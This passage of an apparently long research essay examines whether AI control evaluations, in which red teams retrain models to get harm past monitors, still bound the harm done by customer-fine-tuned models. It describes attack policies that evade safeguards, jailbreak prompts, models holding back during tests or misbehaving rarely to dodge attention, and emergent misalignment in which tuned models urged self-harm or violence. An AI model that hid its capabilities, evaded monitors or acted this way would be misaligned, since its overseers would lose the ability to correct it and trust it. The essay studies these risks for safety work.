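# Whether worst-case red-team assumptions in AI control evaluations already cover customer fine-tuning

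## What a control evaluation measures, and how customers fine-tune models

AI control is a branch of AI safety research on how to use AI models safely even when nobody can be sure that they are not hostile. Its central tool is the control evaluation, which tests whether the safeguards around a model (monitoring, human review and limits on what the model can access) would prevent harm even if the model were trying to cause it. A developer can run this test before deploying a model, but customers often fine-tune the released model, training it further on their own documents, examples and goals, and build the altered version into their products. Does the developer's test result still hold for that version?

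Control evaluations may already cover customer fine-tuning, because they assume the worst about the model and the red team may retrain it to be as damaging as possible. A model that a company trains to sort invoices should be less dangerous than that. But the company may have data and computing power that the red team lacked, or aims that the red team did not think of, and its product may run behind different safeguards or none.

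### What the test measures

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights.

In a control evaluation, the evaluators treat one model, the untrusted model, as possibly hostile. A red team plays the part of that model and searches for an attack policy, a way of behaving that aims to cause harm despite the safeguards. The model's weights and instructions determine this policy. The red team may write new instructions and may also change the weights by further training. The evaluators then run the model on a set of tasks with the safeguards in place and count how often it causes harm. The safeguards may rely on a second model, the trusted model, which the evaluators assume is not hostile.

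Suppose a red team tries ten attack policies. Nine of them get harm past the safeguards in fewer than 1 run in 100, and the tenth does so in 3 runs in 100. The developer takes 3 percent as its worst-case bound, a ceiling on the harm rate in actual use, reasoning that a model with a less effective plan, or one that isn't trying to cause harm, should cause harm no more often. That bound depends on how well the red team searched. If it missed an eleventh policy that would have reached 10 percent, then 3 percent was never a ceiling, regardless of what customers did afterwards.

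One reason for the red team to retrain the model, rather than just instruct it to misbehave, is that developers train their models to refuse such instructions, and a refusal doesn't show what the model could do. A hostile model might also hold back during a test. Training is a way around both problems. Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to show a capability it already has, by prompting, tools or training.

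An alignment test instead measures the model's propensity, meaning what it is inclined to do. The evaluators might give the model an easy chance to cheat at a task and record how often it takes the chance. A low rate is reassuring about the version they tested, but later training can change the model's inclinations, and the result may then no longer hold. A control evaluation assumes the model is inclined to misbehave and measures what it could get away with, so the result depends on capability. A model that never misbehaves can do perfectly in an alignment test and still fail a control evaluation if it could get past the safeguards whenever it tried. If a customer's fine-tuning only makes the model more inclined to misbehave, the control evaluation has already assumed that inclination. This is the main reason to hope that a control result survives customer fine-tuning in cases where an alignment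 result would not.

### How customers fine-tune

In customer fine-tuning, someone other than the developer trains a released model further for their own purposes. The methods differ mostly in what the customer has to supply.

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples that each pair an input with the answer the customer wants. Training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to give answers of that kind. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, which one employee could write in a few weeks.

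Low-rank adapters (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation) are a cheaper way to train the model, whatever data the customer supplies. A block of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, and full fine-tuning may change all of them. An adapter leaves W unchanged and learns two smaller blocks, B with 4,096 rows and r columns and A with r rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses W + BA instead of W. With r set to 16, the customer trains 131,072 numbers, under 1 percent of the original block. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, an adapter costs less and needs less training data, while full fine-tuning has higher potential quality. Customers choose the adapter's size on Google's service. A larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and longer training.

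In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or a second model that scores each answer. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes how the platform samples several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and the platform updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In OpenAI's worked example, the model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the score comes from an exact match on the verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and the other half from a second model that rates the explanation between 0 and 1.

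A customer's objective enters training most directly through the grader, because the customer decides what earns a high score. OpenAI says this kind of training cannot work on a task where the model never succeeds, because there are no good answers to reinforce. It can work on a task where the model succeeds one time in fifty.

In continued pretraining, the customer supplies raw documents, such as manuals, case files or source code, and the model learns to predict their text, much as it did in its first phase of training. This requires no example answers or grader. The course provider Educative describes the purpose as expanding the model's knowledge of a domain.

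A customer can also combine these methods, for instance by training on raw documents first, then on examples, then with a grader. Fine-tuning can therefore range from a clerk uploading 200 sample letters to a company running something close to a developer's own training process. In the company's case, it is much less obvious that a red team has already covered every way the customer might change the model.

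### Who can fine-tune what at the end of 2026

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for its GPT-3.5 model in August 2023. By April 2024, according to OpenAI, thousands of organizations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI is now closing the service in stages, which it lists in *Deprecations*, its public schedule of retirements. From 7 May 2026, organizations that had never run fine-tuning could no longer start. From 2 July, organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer create new training jobs. The remaining customers lose that ability on 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in the schedule.

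Reinforcement fine-tuning on OpenAI's platform may already have ended. The company offered it only for o4-mini, which it had scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026. But OpenAI will keep running the models that customers have already trained until it retires their base models, so some could still be in use well into 2027. Whether a test of the base model covers them remains relevant for as long as they run.

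Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, had moved in the opposite direction a few months before OpenAI's notice. In February, it told current customers that they could continue fine-tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Foundry blog). Microsoft may have changed its plans since.

Google has expanded customer fine-tuning throughout the year. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash on 15 June, and a preview of supervised fine-tuning for the same model and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite a week later. Later entries show that in September Google Cloud let customers set up reinforcement jobs from its web console, with rewards determined by Python code they write or by another model. Supervised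 fine-tuning for the Gemini 3 models left preview on 19 October, and Google added Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. All of these models belong to Google's faster and cheaper Flash line. Google also released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 13 October and 18 November, but as of 23 November it had not announced tuning for any of them.

Anthropic's offer is much more limited. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* that customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's most compact model. It described Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers, as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. On 30 July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still had Claude 3 Haiku as the only Claude model in its table. Google Cloud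 also sells access to Claude and added Claude Fable 5.2 in November, without mentioning fine-tuning.

So customers of these closed models mostly fine-tune the small or old ones, which is mildly reassuring if the developer is worried about what its strongest model could do.

Amazon's own Nova models are the exception. On 2 December 2025, AWS announced Nova Forge, a service that lets customers start from checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights saved partway through training (*Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025). Customers can choose a checkpoint from pre-training (the first phase, on raw text), mid-training or post-training (the phase that shapes the model's behaviour). They can also mix their own data with data curated by Amazon, and run reinforcement fine-tuning with reward functions in their own environments. According to the user guide, AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*, these materials are available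 for every stage of training, and subscribers can use new Nova models before they are widely available.

Starting from a pre-training checkpoint strains the definition of customer fine-tuning, because the customer trains a separate model from an earlier version of the released one instead of modifying the released model itself. A red team that retrained the released model began from different weights, so its results apply to the customer's model only if training could have made the two models do much the same things. AWS includes a toolkit for aligning the new model with Amazon's guidelines and moderating its responses in use, but the customer has to apply it.

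Customers can also fine-tune open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run outside the developer's systems. A company with its own hardware can fine-tune these models however it likes, and cloud companies now do much of the work for those without. In March 2026, AWS extended managed training to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and to several models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Customers can therefore still fine-tune an OpenAI model on Amazon's machines, despite OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning.

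Going by its own description of a product still in public preview, the data company Snowflake offers the widest range of these services. Its customers can train open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek on their company data by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or continued pretraining, updating either adapters or all the weights. Advanced users can write their own training loops and define what the training optimizes. One customer, the software-reliability company ResolveAI, describes jobs that run on hundreds to more than a thousand GPUs, the chips used for AI training. These claims come from Snowflake, which also chose the testimonial, but the jobs described are much larger than fine-tuning on a few hundred example letters.

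### Where the tuned model runs

A control evaluation measures the harm rate of a model together with its safeguards. So besides who trained the model, it also matters whether the tuned model still runs behind the safeguards that the evaluators tested.

In the hosted case, the tuned model stays on the developer's servers. With Google's Gemini service, for example, the customer uploads data, Google trains the model, and the customer sends requests to it in Google's cloud without ever holding the weights. OpenAI's service works the same way for customers who still have access to it. The developer can intervene before training, as OpenAI does by automatically screening training files. It can also keep its monitoring in place around the tuned model and withdraw the model later. Hosting allows the developer to apply the safeguards it tested but doesn't guarantee that it will.

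When a customer downloads the model, the tuned version runs outside the developer's systems. The developer cannot see the training data or the requests, and it cannot switch anything off. The only safeguards are those the new operator chose to build. A worst-case bound from the developer's own evaluation therefore does not apply to this set-up, even if the red team's search was flawless.

For the purposes of a control evaluation, a customer's tuned model can count as downloaded even when a vendor hosts it. Snowflake, for example, keeps the weights of its customers' tuned models inside its own managed environment, with role-based controls over who may train and use them. But Snowflake did not develop Qwen or DeepSeek, and its access controls are not the safeguards that those models' developers may have tested. The same holds for the service announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import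 is now available* (2025), which lets customers import models they have customized and run them on Amazon's servers. Amazon offers its own guardrails and evaluation tools for these models, which customers can integrate.

Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock and OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud are somewhere in between. As with models the developer hosts, the customer never gets the weights, but the servers belong to the developer's business partner. Whether a control result still applies depends on which safeguards the two companies have agreed to run there, and customers can rarely check.

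## The case that a worst-case test already covers customers' models

The developer's old test result is most likely to still apply when a customer's fine-tuned model stays on the developer's servers, behind the same safeguards that the red team attacked. There is a simple argument that it does apply in this case.

The red team could retrain the model to be as harmful as possible, while customers mostly retrain it to be useful at tasks such as sorting invoices. Training a model to be harmful should produce more harm than training it for a useful task. A customer's model should therefore cause harm no more often than the red team's worst model did, so the developer doesn't need to repeat the evaluation for every customer.

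The argument still works if a customer's training makes the model hostile, because the evaluation already assumed a hostile model. It would fail if the customer's model were better at getting harm past the safeguards than the red team's worst model was. The red team may also have had advantages that a model made hostile by accident in a customer's training would usually lack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's research plan, suggests giving red teams unrealistic advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, so that the test is harsher than anything the developer expects to face.

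The argument also doesn't require every customer to mean well. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing fine-tuned models, examined a varied selection of publicly shared fine-tunes of small open-weight models. Some were for coding or operating other software, but the makers of others had trained them on harmful data or deliberately removed their refusals. The selection wasn't random, so it can't show how common such models are. But removing refusals is an ordinary step for a red team, so a customer who does only that has gone no further than the red team. A customer who sets out to cause harm is a bigger problem for the argument, because they are looking for the same thing as the red team and may look harder.

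### What researchers have argued about similar cases

No published study seems to have tested this inference directly. A direct test would mean running a control evaluation on a released model, collecting versions customers fine-tuned, and measuring whether any exceeded the bound under the same safeguards. The argument here is therefore a reconstruction from what researchers have written about similar cases.

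The nearest published statement of this argument is in *Near and medium term AI control safety cases*, an essay written for an application to the British government's AI Security Institute. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.) According to the essay, a control evaluation's bound on damage holds regardless of what caused the bad behaviour, whether the model became misaligned by itself or a user prompted it to misbehave. Customer fine-tuning looks like another such cause, and the reasoning doesn't obviously exclude it. But the essay defines a capability as what a team of people can get a model to do "without re-training too much", and some customers retrain their models a great deal.

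Shah and colleagues describe the same inference for misuse by outsiders: if the developer's own staff can't get a model to cause harm, an outsider won't either. They call this the naive argument and add that a malicious outsider may put in much more effort than the developer did. They treat control evaluations as an extension of this kind of test, so the same caveat applies there.

OpenAI used similar reasoning before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that AWS customers can now fine-tune. It trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write that they wanted to find the upper limit of what a malicious user could do with it. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a compute budget of at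 least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They also note that training for ordinary science or security work could raise the same dangerous capabilities as a by-product. If the upper limit is sound, it should cover those well-meaning users too.

On average, OpenAI's fine-tuned model remained less capable than o3, which the company had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both areas. This result contributed to the release decision. The study is the closest thing to a worked example of the argument, but it measured what the model could do without safeguards. Wallace and colleagues also concede that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, since their training dataset was fairly small and their tools were basic.

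*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the opposite default. It proposes a safety documentation template with a notice that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to derivative models and that anyone who fine-tunes the model must supply new evaluations. The template covers properties such as alignment, truthfulness, bias and privacy, which are largely matters of propensity. A control result could therefore be an exception, but anyone who claims that it is has to show why.

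### The three premises

The harm rate H(p; S, T) is the share of runs that end in harm when a model following policy p works on tasks drawn from T under safeguards S. The evaluators decide beforehand what counts as harm.

Call the red team's most damaging policy r. The evaluation reports H(r; S, T), and the developer reads that figure as a ceiling. If a customer's model follows policy c, the developer would like to know that

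H(c; S, T) ≤ H(r; S, T)

and that the customer's model really does run under S and on T. Nobody has measured the left-hand side, so the developer has to infer it. Three premises would be enough:

1. The red team was free to search policies at least as harmful as any that a customer reaches.
2. Its search came close to the worst of the policies it was free to search.
3. The safeguards, the tasks and the definition of harm are the same for the customer's model as they were in the test.

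Let M be the highest harm rate among all the policies that the red team was free to build. By premise 1, no customer's policy has a harm rate above M. By premise 2, the policy that the red team found has a harm rate of at least M − e, where e is some small shortfall. Together these give

H(c; S, T) ≤ M ≤ H(r; S, T) + e.

By Premise 3, H(c; S, T) is the customer's actual harm rate, rather than the rate the model would have in the developer's test. So the customer's harm rate exceeds the reported figure by at most e. The figure itself is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if e is zero, and the developer doesn't know e.

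The first two premises ask for more than the conclusion strictly needs. Suppose the worst policy that the red team could have built would cause harm in 6 percent of runs, the worst it actually found does so in 4 percent, and no customer's model exceeds 1 percent. The red team missed by a wide margin and the bound still holds. I suspect

 that this is why the argument is so persuasive for an ordinary invoice-sorter: it relies less on a near-perfect search than on the distance between a model trained for harm and one trained for invoices. If a customer has rare data and a great deal of compute, that distance may disappear, and then the quality of the search matters.

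Premise 3 is also stricter than necessary, since a customer with better safeguards than the tested ones does the bound no harm. Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, allow for this. They work through a hypothetical AI agent that a company uses internally and that must not leak sensitive information. Their case depends on three claims:

- the red team adequately elicited the model's ability to leak data;
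- the safeguards are at least as effective in use as they were in the test;
- the developer extrapolates conservatively from the test to actual use.

The essay on near- and medium-term safety cases similarly requires a capable enough red team and a test in which causing harm is no harder than in real use.

Neither work has a separate counterpart to premise 1, and neither needs one while the developer deploys the same model it gave the red team. Once customers train the model further, the developer also has to ask whether the red team could have built a model as harmful as any that a customer can build. A red team that could only write new instructions or train a small adapter may not have been able to match a customer who updates all the weights.

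In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, a co-author of the safety case sketch recalls once thinking of a control evaluation as a magic box that takes in a red team and some compute and produces a reliable bound on risk. Working through the details changed that view, partly because it was unclear how far the red team should be free to modify the model and whether the stand-in harms in the test resembled real ones. Restricting the modifications too tightly undermines premise 1, and using unrealistic stand-ins undermines premise 3. The co-author doubts that experiments can settle all such questions and expects safety cases to involve a fair amount of judgement.

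### A model at least as harmful, not the same model

Premise 1 does not require that the red team could have trained the customer's exact model. That requirement would be inclusion, meaning that the customer's policy is one of those the red team searched. Inclusion rarely holds in practice, because the red team has never seen the customer's invoices and there are too many customers to imitate one by one.

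The bound needs only dominance, which means that the red team found some policy with a harm rate at least as high as that of the customer's model, under the same safeguards and on the same tasks. If a bridge has carried a forty-tonne lorry, an engineer can let a van across without testing that van. Given dominance, the bound holds even if the red team's model is bad at sorting invoices and knows nothing about the customer's business.

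Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, apply this idea to open-weight releases. They advise developers to consider a range of possible downstream versions and to assess the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, meaning the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract by fine-tuning. A developer following this advice has to find something as dangerous as the worst version, without having to predict each one. But the best-equipped outsiders in the framework have expertise, data and compute comparable to a developer's own, so a red team with a few weeks and a modest budget could easily fail to match them.

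A red team may also be free to build a more harmful model without having built one. With full access to the weights and an unlimited budget, it might satisfy premise 1 before it has found anything. Premise 2 covers the remaining work of building that model.

The developer learns less from dominance than from inclusion. If the red team had tested the customer's exact policy, the developer would know that policy's harm rate and could measure it again under other safeguards. Dominance shows only that r is at least as harmful as c under S and on T. Under different safeguards, c could be more harmful than r, because measures that stop r may not stop c.

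### Three customers

In a hypothetical case, the red team's worst policy completes 40 percent of the harmful tasks it attempts, and the safeguards fail to stop 5 percent of those completed tasks. Its harm rate is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, so the developer adopts a worst-case bound of 2 percent. Three customers then fine-tune the model, and all three versions are hostile.

| Model | Harmful tasks completed | Share of those that go unstopped | Harm rate | Covered by the 2% bound? |
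|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team's worst | 40% | 5% | 2% | – |
| Customer A's | at most 40% | at most 5% | at most 2% | Yes |
| Customer B's | 70% | 5% | 3.5% | No |
| Customer C's | 40% | 10% | 4% | No |

Customer A's training made the model hostile but no better at the tasks or at getting past the safeguards. The red team's model was already hostile, so the worst-case test's bound still holds.

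Customer B trained its model on years of specialised records, which made the model better at difficult work, including the harmful tasks. If the red team could not have built such a model because it lacked comparable data, premise 1 failed. If it could have built one but stopped too early, premise 2 failed. The harm rate is 3.5 percent in both cases, but more time would help the red team only if it already had the data it needed.

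A control evaluation isn't meant to rely on the model's good behaviour, even though the actual harm rate of Customer B's model might have been close to zero if it had not turned hostile.

Customer C's model is no more capable than the red team's, but it runs in a product that lets through twice as many completed harmful tasks. A better search would not have helped, because the evaluation measured the harm rate under different safeguards. The two problems can also combine. Customer B's model in Customer C's product would have a harm rate of 0.70 × 0.10, or 7 percent, which is three and a half times the bound.

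Given these figures, a developer willing to tolerate 5 percent could accept either B or C alone, but not the combination. It would need new measurements to know that, since the original evaluation showed only 2 percent.

### The true maximum, the worst policy found and the measured rate

Evaluators estimate the harm rate of the red team's worst policy from a limited number of runs, so the 2 percent in the example would have some sampling error. If they counted 10 harms in 500 runs, the policy's actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 3.6 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval, if the runs are independent). More runs would narrow that range. With 200 harms in 10,000 runs, it would be about 1.7 to 2.3 percent.

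Running the same policy, r, more times does not narrow the gap between its harmfulness and the true maximum, M. After a million runs, the evaluators would know almost exactly how harmful r is, but they could find a worse policy only by searching further.

Every policy the red team finds shows that the true maximum is at least as high as that policy's harm rate. The harm rate of r is therefore a lower bound on M, but the developer uses it as an upper bound for customers' models. Simulated tampering probably gets closer to the worst case than ordinary testing does, but it still gives a lower bound, although Tse and colleagues write that it gives tighter upper bounds on worst-case behaviour. Shah and colleagues are more careful. They say that stress tests are better at establishing weaknesses than at guaranteeing their absence, because there may be a method of attack that nobody used. The *International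 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that a red team's failure to find risks doesn't mean the risks are low. The outcome can depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

Choosing the worst of several measured policies introduces a smaller distortion. If the red team tests ten policies on a few hundred runs each and reports the highest rate, that rate will tend to be somewhat too high, because luck probably helped that policy rank first. The error is on the cautious side, but it doesn't make up for policies the red team missed. Fresh runs of the chosen policy would remove the error.

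For rare harms, even the sampling error is hard to reduce. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many trials a claim of safety requires. Suppose a system passes if it causes no harm in any trial, and the evaluators want at most a 5 percent chance of passing a system whose true harm rate is 1 percent. They need 299 independent trials. By the same arithmetic, a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials, and 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000. That many trials would be hard to run if each were a long task with safeguards and human reviewers in place.

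Kaur also stresses that a harm rate depends on how the testers tried to elicit harm, how they scored it, which threats they considered and how they sampled the trials, as well as on the model. So 299 clean runs of one attack policy support a claim about that policy, and the developer still needs premise 2 to make claims about other policies.

There is no comparable formula for the shortfall e, but Kaur's analysis suggests what evidence about the search might be useful. A red team's failure is informative if the team would probably have succeeded against a dangerous system and probably not against a safe one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, those chances are 90 percent and 10 percent, and a single failed attempt provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 harmless answers to a fixed set of prompts testing for a 1-in-1,000 harm. A developer could apply the same idea by first giving its red team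 a set-up with weaknesses the developer already knows about. If the team misses those, its failure to find anything worse than 2 percent in the real test is weak evidence of what a customer's model could do.

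## Fine-tuning that changes what a model is inclined to do

Customer A's fine-tuning made the model hostile but no more capable, and the 2 percent bound still held. The worst-case assumption works best for changes like this, which affect only a model's propensity.

A model with a given set of abilities can follow many policies. It can do its work honestly, sabotage it clumsily, or carry out the most damaging plan the red team found. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the harm rates of these policies under the tested safeguards, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the shares of runs in which the model follows each one. Its overall harm rate is

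H = q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + … + qₙhₙ.

This is a weighted average, so it can't be higher than the largest h. The q's describe the model's propensity and the h's depend on its capability and the safeguards, so fine-tuning that changes only propensity changes the q's and leaves every h the same. If the red team found the policy with the largest h, that policy's harm rate is an upper bound for every possible mix.

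| Model | Honest work (harm rate 0%) | Clumsy sabotage (0.5%) | Red team's worst policy (2%) | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 99% of runs | 1% | 0% | 0.005% |
| After a customer's careless tuning | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Completely hostile | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2% |

In this made-up example, careless tuning makes the model 80 times as harmful, but the harm is still a fifth of the bound. The calculation is the same whether the customer used bad data by accident or on purpose, or the model was hostile before its release.

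The calculation assumes that the list of policies is complete. For example, a model might misbehave only occasionally because rare misbehaviour attracts less attention. That is a separate policy with its own harm rate, and the calculation covers it only if the red team has tried it. Fine-tuning that adds new abilities is a different problem because it can raise the harm rates themselves.

Fine-tuning can greatly change what a model is inclined to do, so a developer cannot rely on its alignment tests alone.

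### Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals

According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on harmful data could misalign a model and that training on harmless data could also degrade its alignment somewhat.

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of harmless fine-tuning on five small open-weight models. They trained a separate version of each model on each of four tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, with 9,000 examples per task. Before and after training, they gave the models harmful requests from three standard collections, and another language model judged whether the answers were harmful. On average, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 32.21 to 39.91 percent.

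The effect varied a lot between models. Averaged over the four tasks, the rate rose by about 13 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and by only half a point for GLM-4-9B. Llama-3-8B became slightly safer when the researchers trained it to answer yes-or-no questions.

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to real customer fine-tuning by testing ten models that other people had already tuned and published, including one for medical consultation, one for financial reasoning and one for Korean. They ran 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around a refusal, on each tuned model and on the model it was made from. The average success rate of the prompts was 44.5 percent on the original models and 53.8 percent on the tuned ones. The rate rose for nine of the ten models, including a version of Phi-4-mini tuned for reasoning in Chinese, where it went from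 25.7 to 58.0 percent. It fell from 40.5 to 32.1 percent for a Russian version of Llama-3.2-1B.

The rates in the two studies aren't comparable, because only Behrouzi and colleagues used jailbreak prompts. Both teams were also presenting methods for restoring lost safety, which may have encouraged them to choose settings where fine-tuning had reduced it.

A bigger worry is that automated judges can produce very different estimates of how often a model gives harmful answers. When Wang and colleagues had a second judge check 2,400 answers from tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, it labeled 80 of them harmful, or about 3 percent. The first judge had put the rate for the same tuned models at about 43 percent. By both judges' ratings, tuning had made the model worse.

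In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned four small models on five harmless datasets, two of which required answers of a single letter or word. Some of the tuned models then answered harmful requests with a stray letter, and the judge wrongly marked many of these answers as unsafe. Only one of the four models became more harmful on average. The SafeGene study also used classification tasks with short answers, so the same error may explain part of the rise there, although the judge was a different one.

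Ordinary fine-tuning probably weakens refusals in many cases, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A developer relying on refusals would need to know how large it is. The size matters much less for the worst-case bound, since a red team can train the refusals away before it measures anything.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals is more likely to help a user who asks for something harmful. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples gives harmful answers to users who asked for nothing harmful.

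Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes. The training data contained no other bad behaviour, but according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original experiment used 6,000 training examples. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent on a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

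As a control, Betley and colleagues trained a model on nearly identical insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the effect. One explanation is that the model learns to behave like the kind of person who would give someone insecure code without telling them, and that this behavior carries over to other contexts.

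The control doesn't always give such a clear result. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model, training on the insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers and training on the security-course version led to 4.5 to 8.0 percent, which is, if anything, the opposite of what was expected. A more sensitive measurement, taken at the first step of training, did show a small difference in the expected direction.

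Other narrow datasets can have much larger effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent. Its honesty score fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent on a test of whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

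Fine-tuning can change what a model is inclined to do with little data. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained the open-weight model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5 percent of the examples, or roughly 300, produced about the same rate, but training on 1 percent did not. Three hundred examples is well within the range Google recommends for supervised fine-tuning. However, all 300 were bad advice, which is very different from a customer's dataset with a few mistakes.

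The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning on decent data causes misalignment. Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts as their misaligning datasets, but with good answers. They found almost no shift towards misbehaviour for the twelve datasets where they could make this comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers that people had written on a public question-and-answer site. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most up-voted ones caused some. Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually increased as the model fitted its training data more closely, so a customer who trains more thoroughly on bad data will tend to get a more misaligned model.

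### A shared direction inside the model

Oddly, fine-tuning on bad code, bad medical advice or bad financial advice has similar effects. Some of the 2026 evidence suggests that all three strengthen something already in the model.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for patterns in these numbers that go with a certain kind of behaviour. Adding such a pattern, called a direction, to the activations pushes the model towards that behaviour.

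Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers, word for word, after instructions that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful. Any difference in the activations therefore had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects and found that the differences lay largely along the same few directions, with more than 600 times the overlap that random directions would give. The original model had these shared directions before any training on bad data.

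Nadaf then ran two experiments to test whether these directions cause the misalignment. The first blocked them throughout training on bad data, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Blocking random directions instead left the share at 27.5 percent. The second experiment added the pattern to the original model without any fine-tuning, and up to 45.4 percent of its answers became misaligned.

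This result warrants caution because it comes from one independent researcher's work on one model, although Nadaf cites another team that found a similar reduction in two models of other sizes. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have done something cruder than remove a misaligned character.

Herbster and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They took a direction associated with honesty from the original Llama-3.3-70B and used it to correct the version tuned on financial advice. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7 percent to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the method, so at least part of the original model's internal organisation survived the tuning.

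If this account is right, it supports the worst-case bound. A customer's bad data would mostly strengthen a tendency that the released weights already contain, and a red team with access to those weights could strengthen it without that data. At the highest dose that kept its answers coherent, Nadaf's altered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight standard questions. This resembles the dominance that the bound requires, although Nadaf measured bad answers rather than harm that gets past safeguards.

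### Misbehaviour that no red team imagined

A red team normally plays a hostile model that is competent and has a clear goal. It probably wouldn't think to play a model that was fine-tuned to write insecure code and now also recommends electrocution. One might therefore object that a bound based on sensible attack policies doesn't apply to models that go wrong in such strange ways.

But strange behaviour breaks the bound only if it causes more of the harm the evaluators measured. Suppose they measured leaks of sensitive data. A model that praises dictators while sorting invoices is behaving very badly, and its developer should want to know, but it hasn't leaked anything. Whether the evaluators should also have measured other harms is a separate question.

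The misalignment rates above therefore can't be compared directly with a worst-case bound. The 40.7 percent for Llama-3.3-70B is how often the model gave bad answers to questions, with no safeguards in place. A model could easily have that rate and still stay within a bound of 2 percent.

#### Incoherent models

This reply applies most easily to incoherent models. A model that answers every request with a stray letter may fail a safety test, as some models tuned by Vishnubhotla and colleagues did, but it can't complete a harmful task that requires twenty correct steps. Its harm rate in a control evaluation should be close to zero.

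Many misaligned models are also partly incoherent. Domingues and colleagues tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The average share of coherent answers fell for every model, by 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B but only negligibly for Qwen3.8-27B. Researchers usually exclude incoherent answers when they calculate misalignment rates, which makes the tuned models look more effective at causing harm than they would be on real tasks.

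An incoherent model could still do damage by accident, for example by deleting the wrong database. If the evaluators count that as harm, the red team can train a model to delete databases on purpose, which should normally cause the harm more often than accidents would.

#### Different kinds of misalignment

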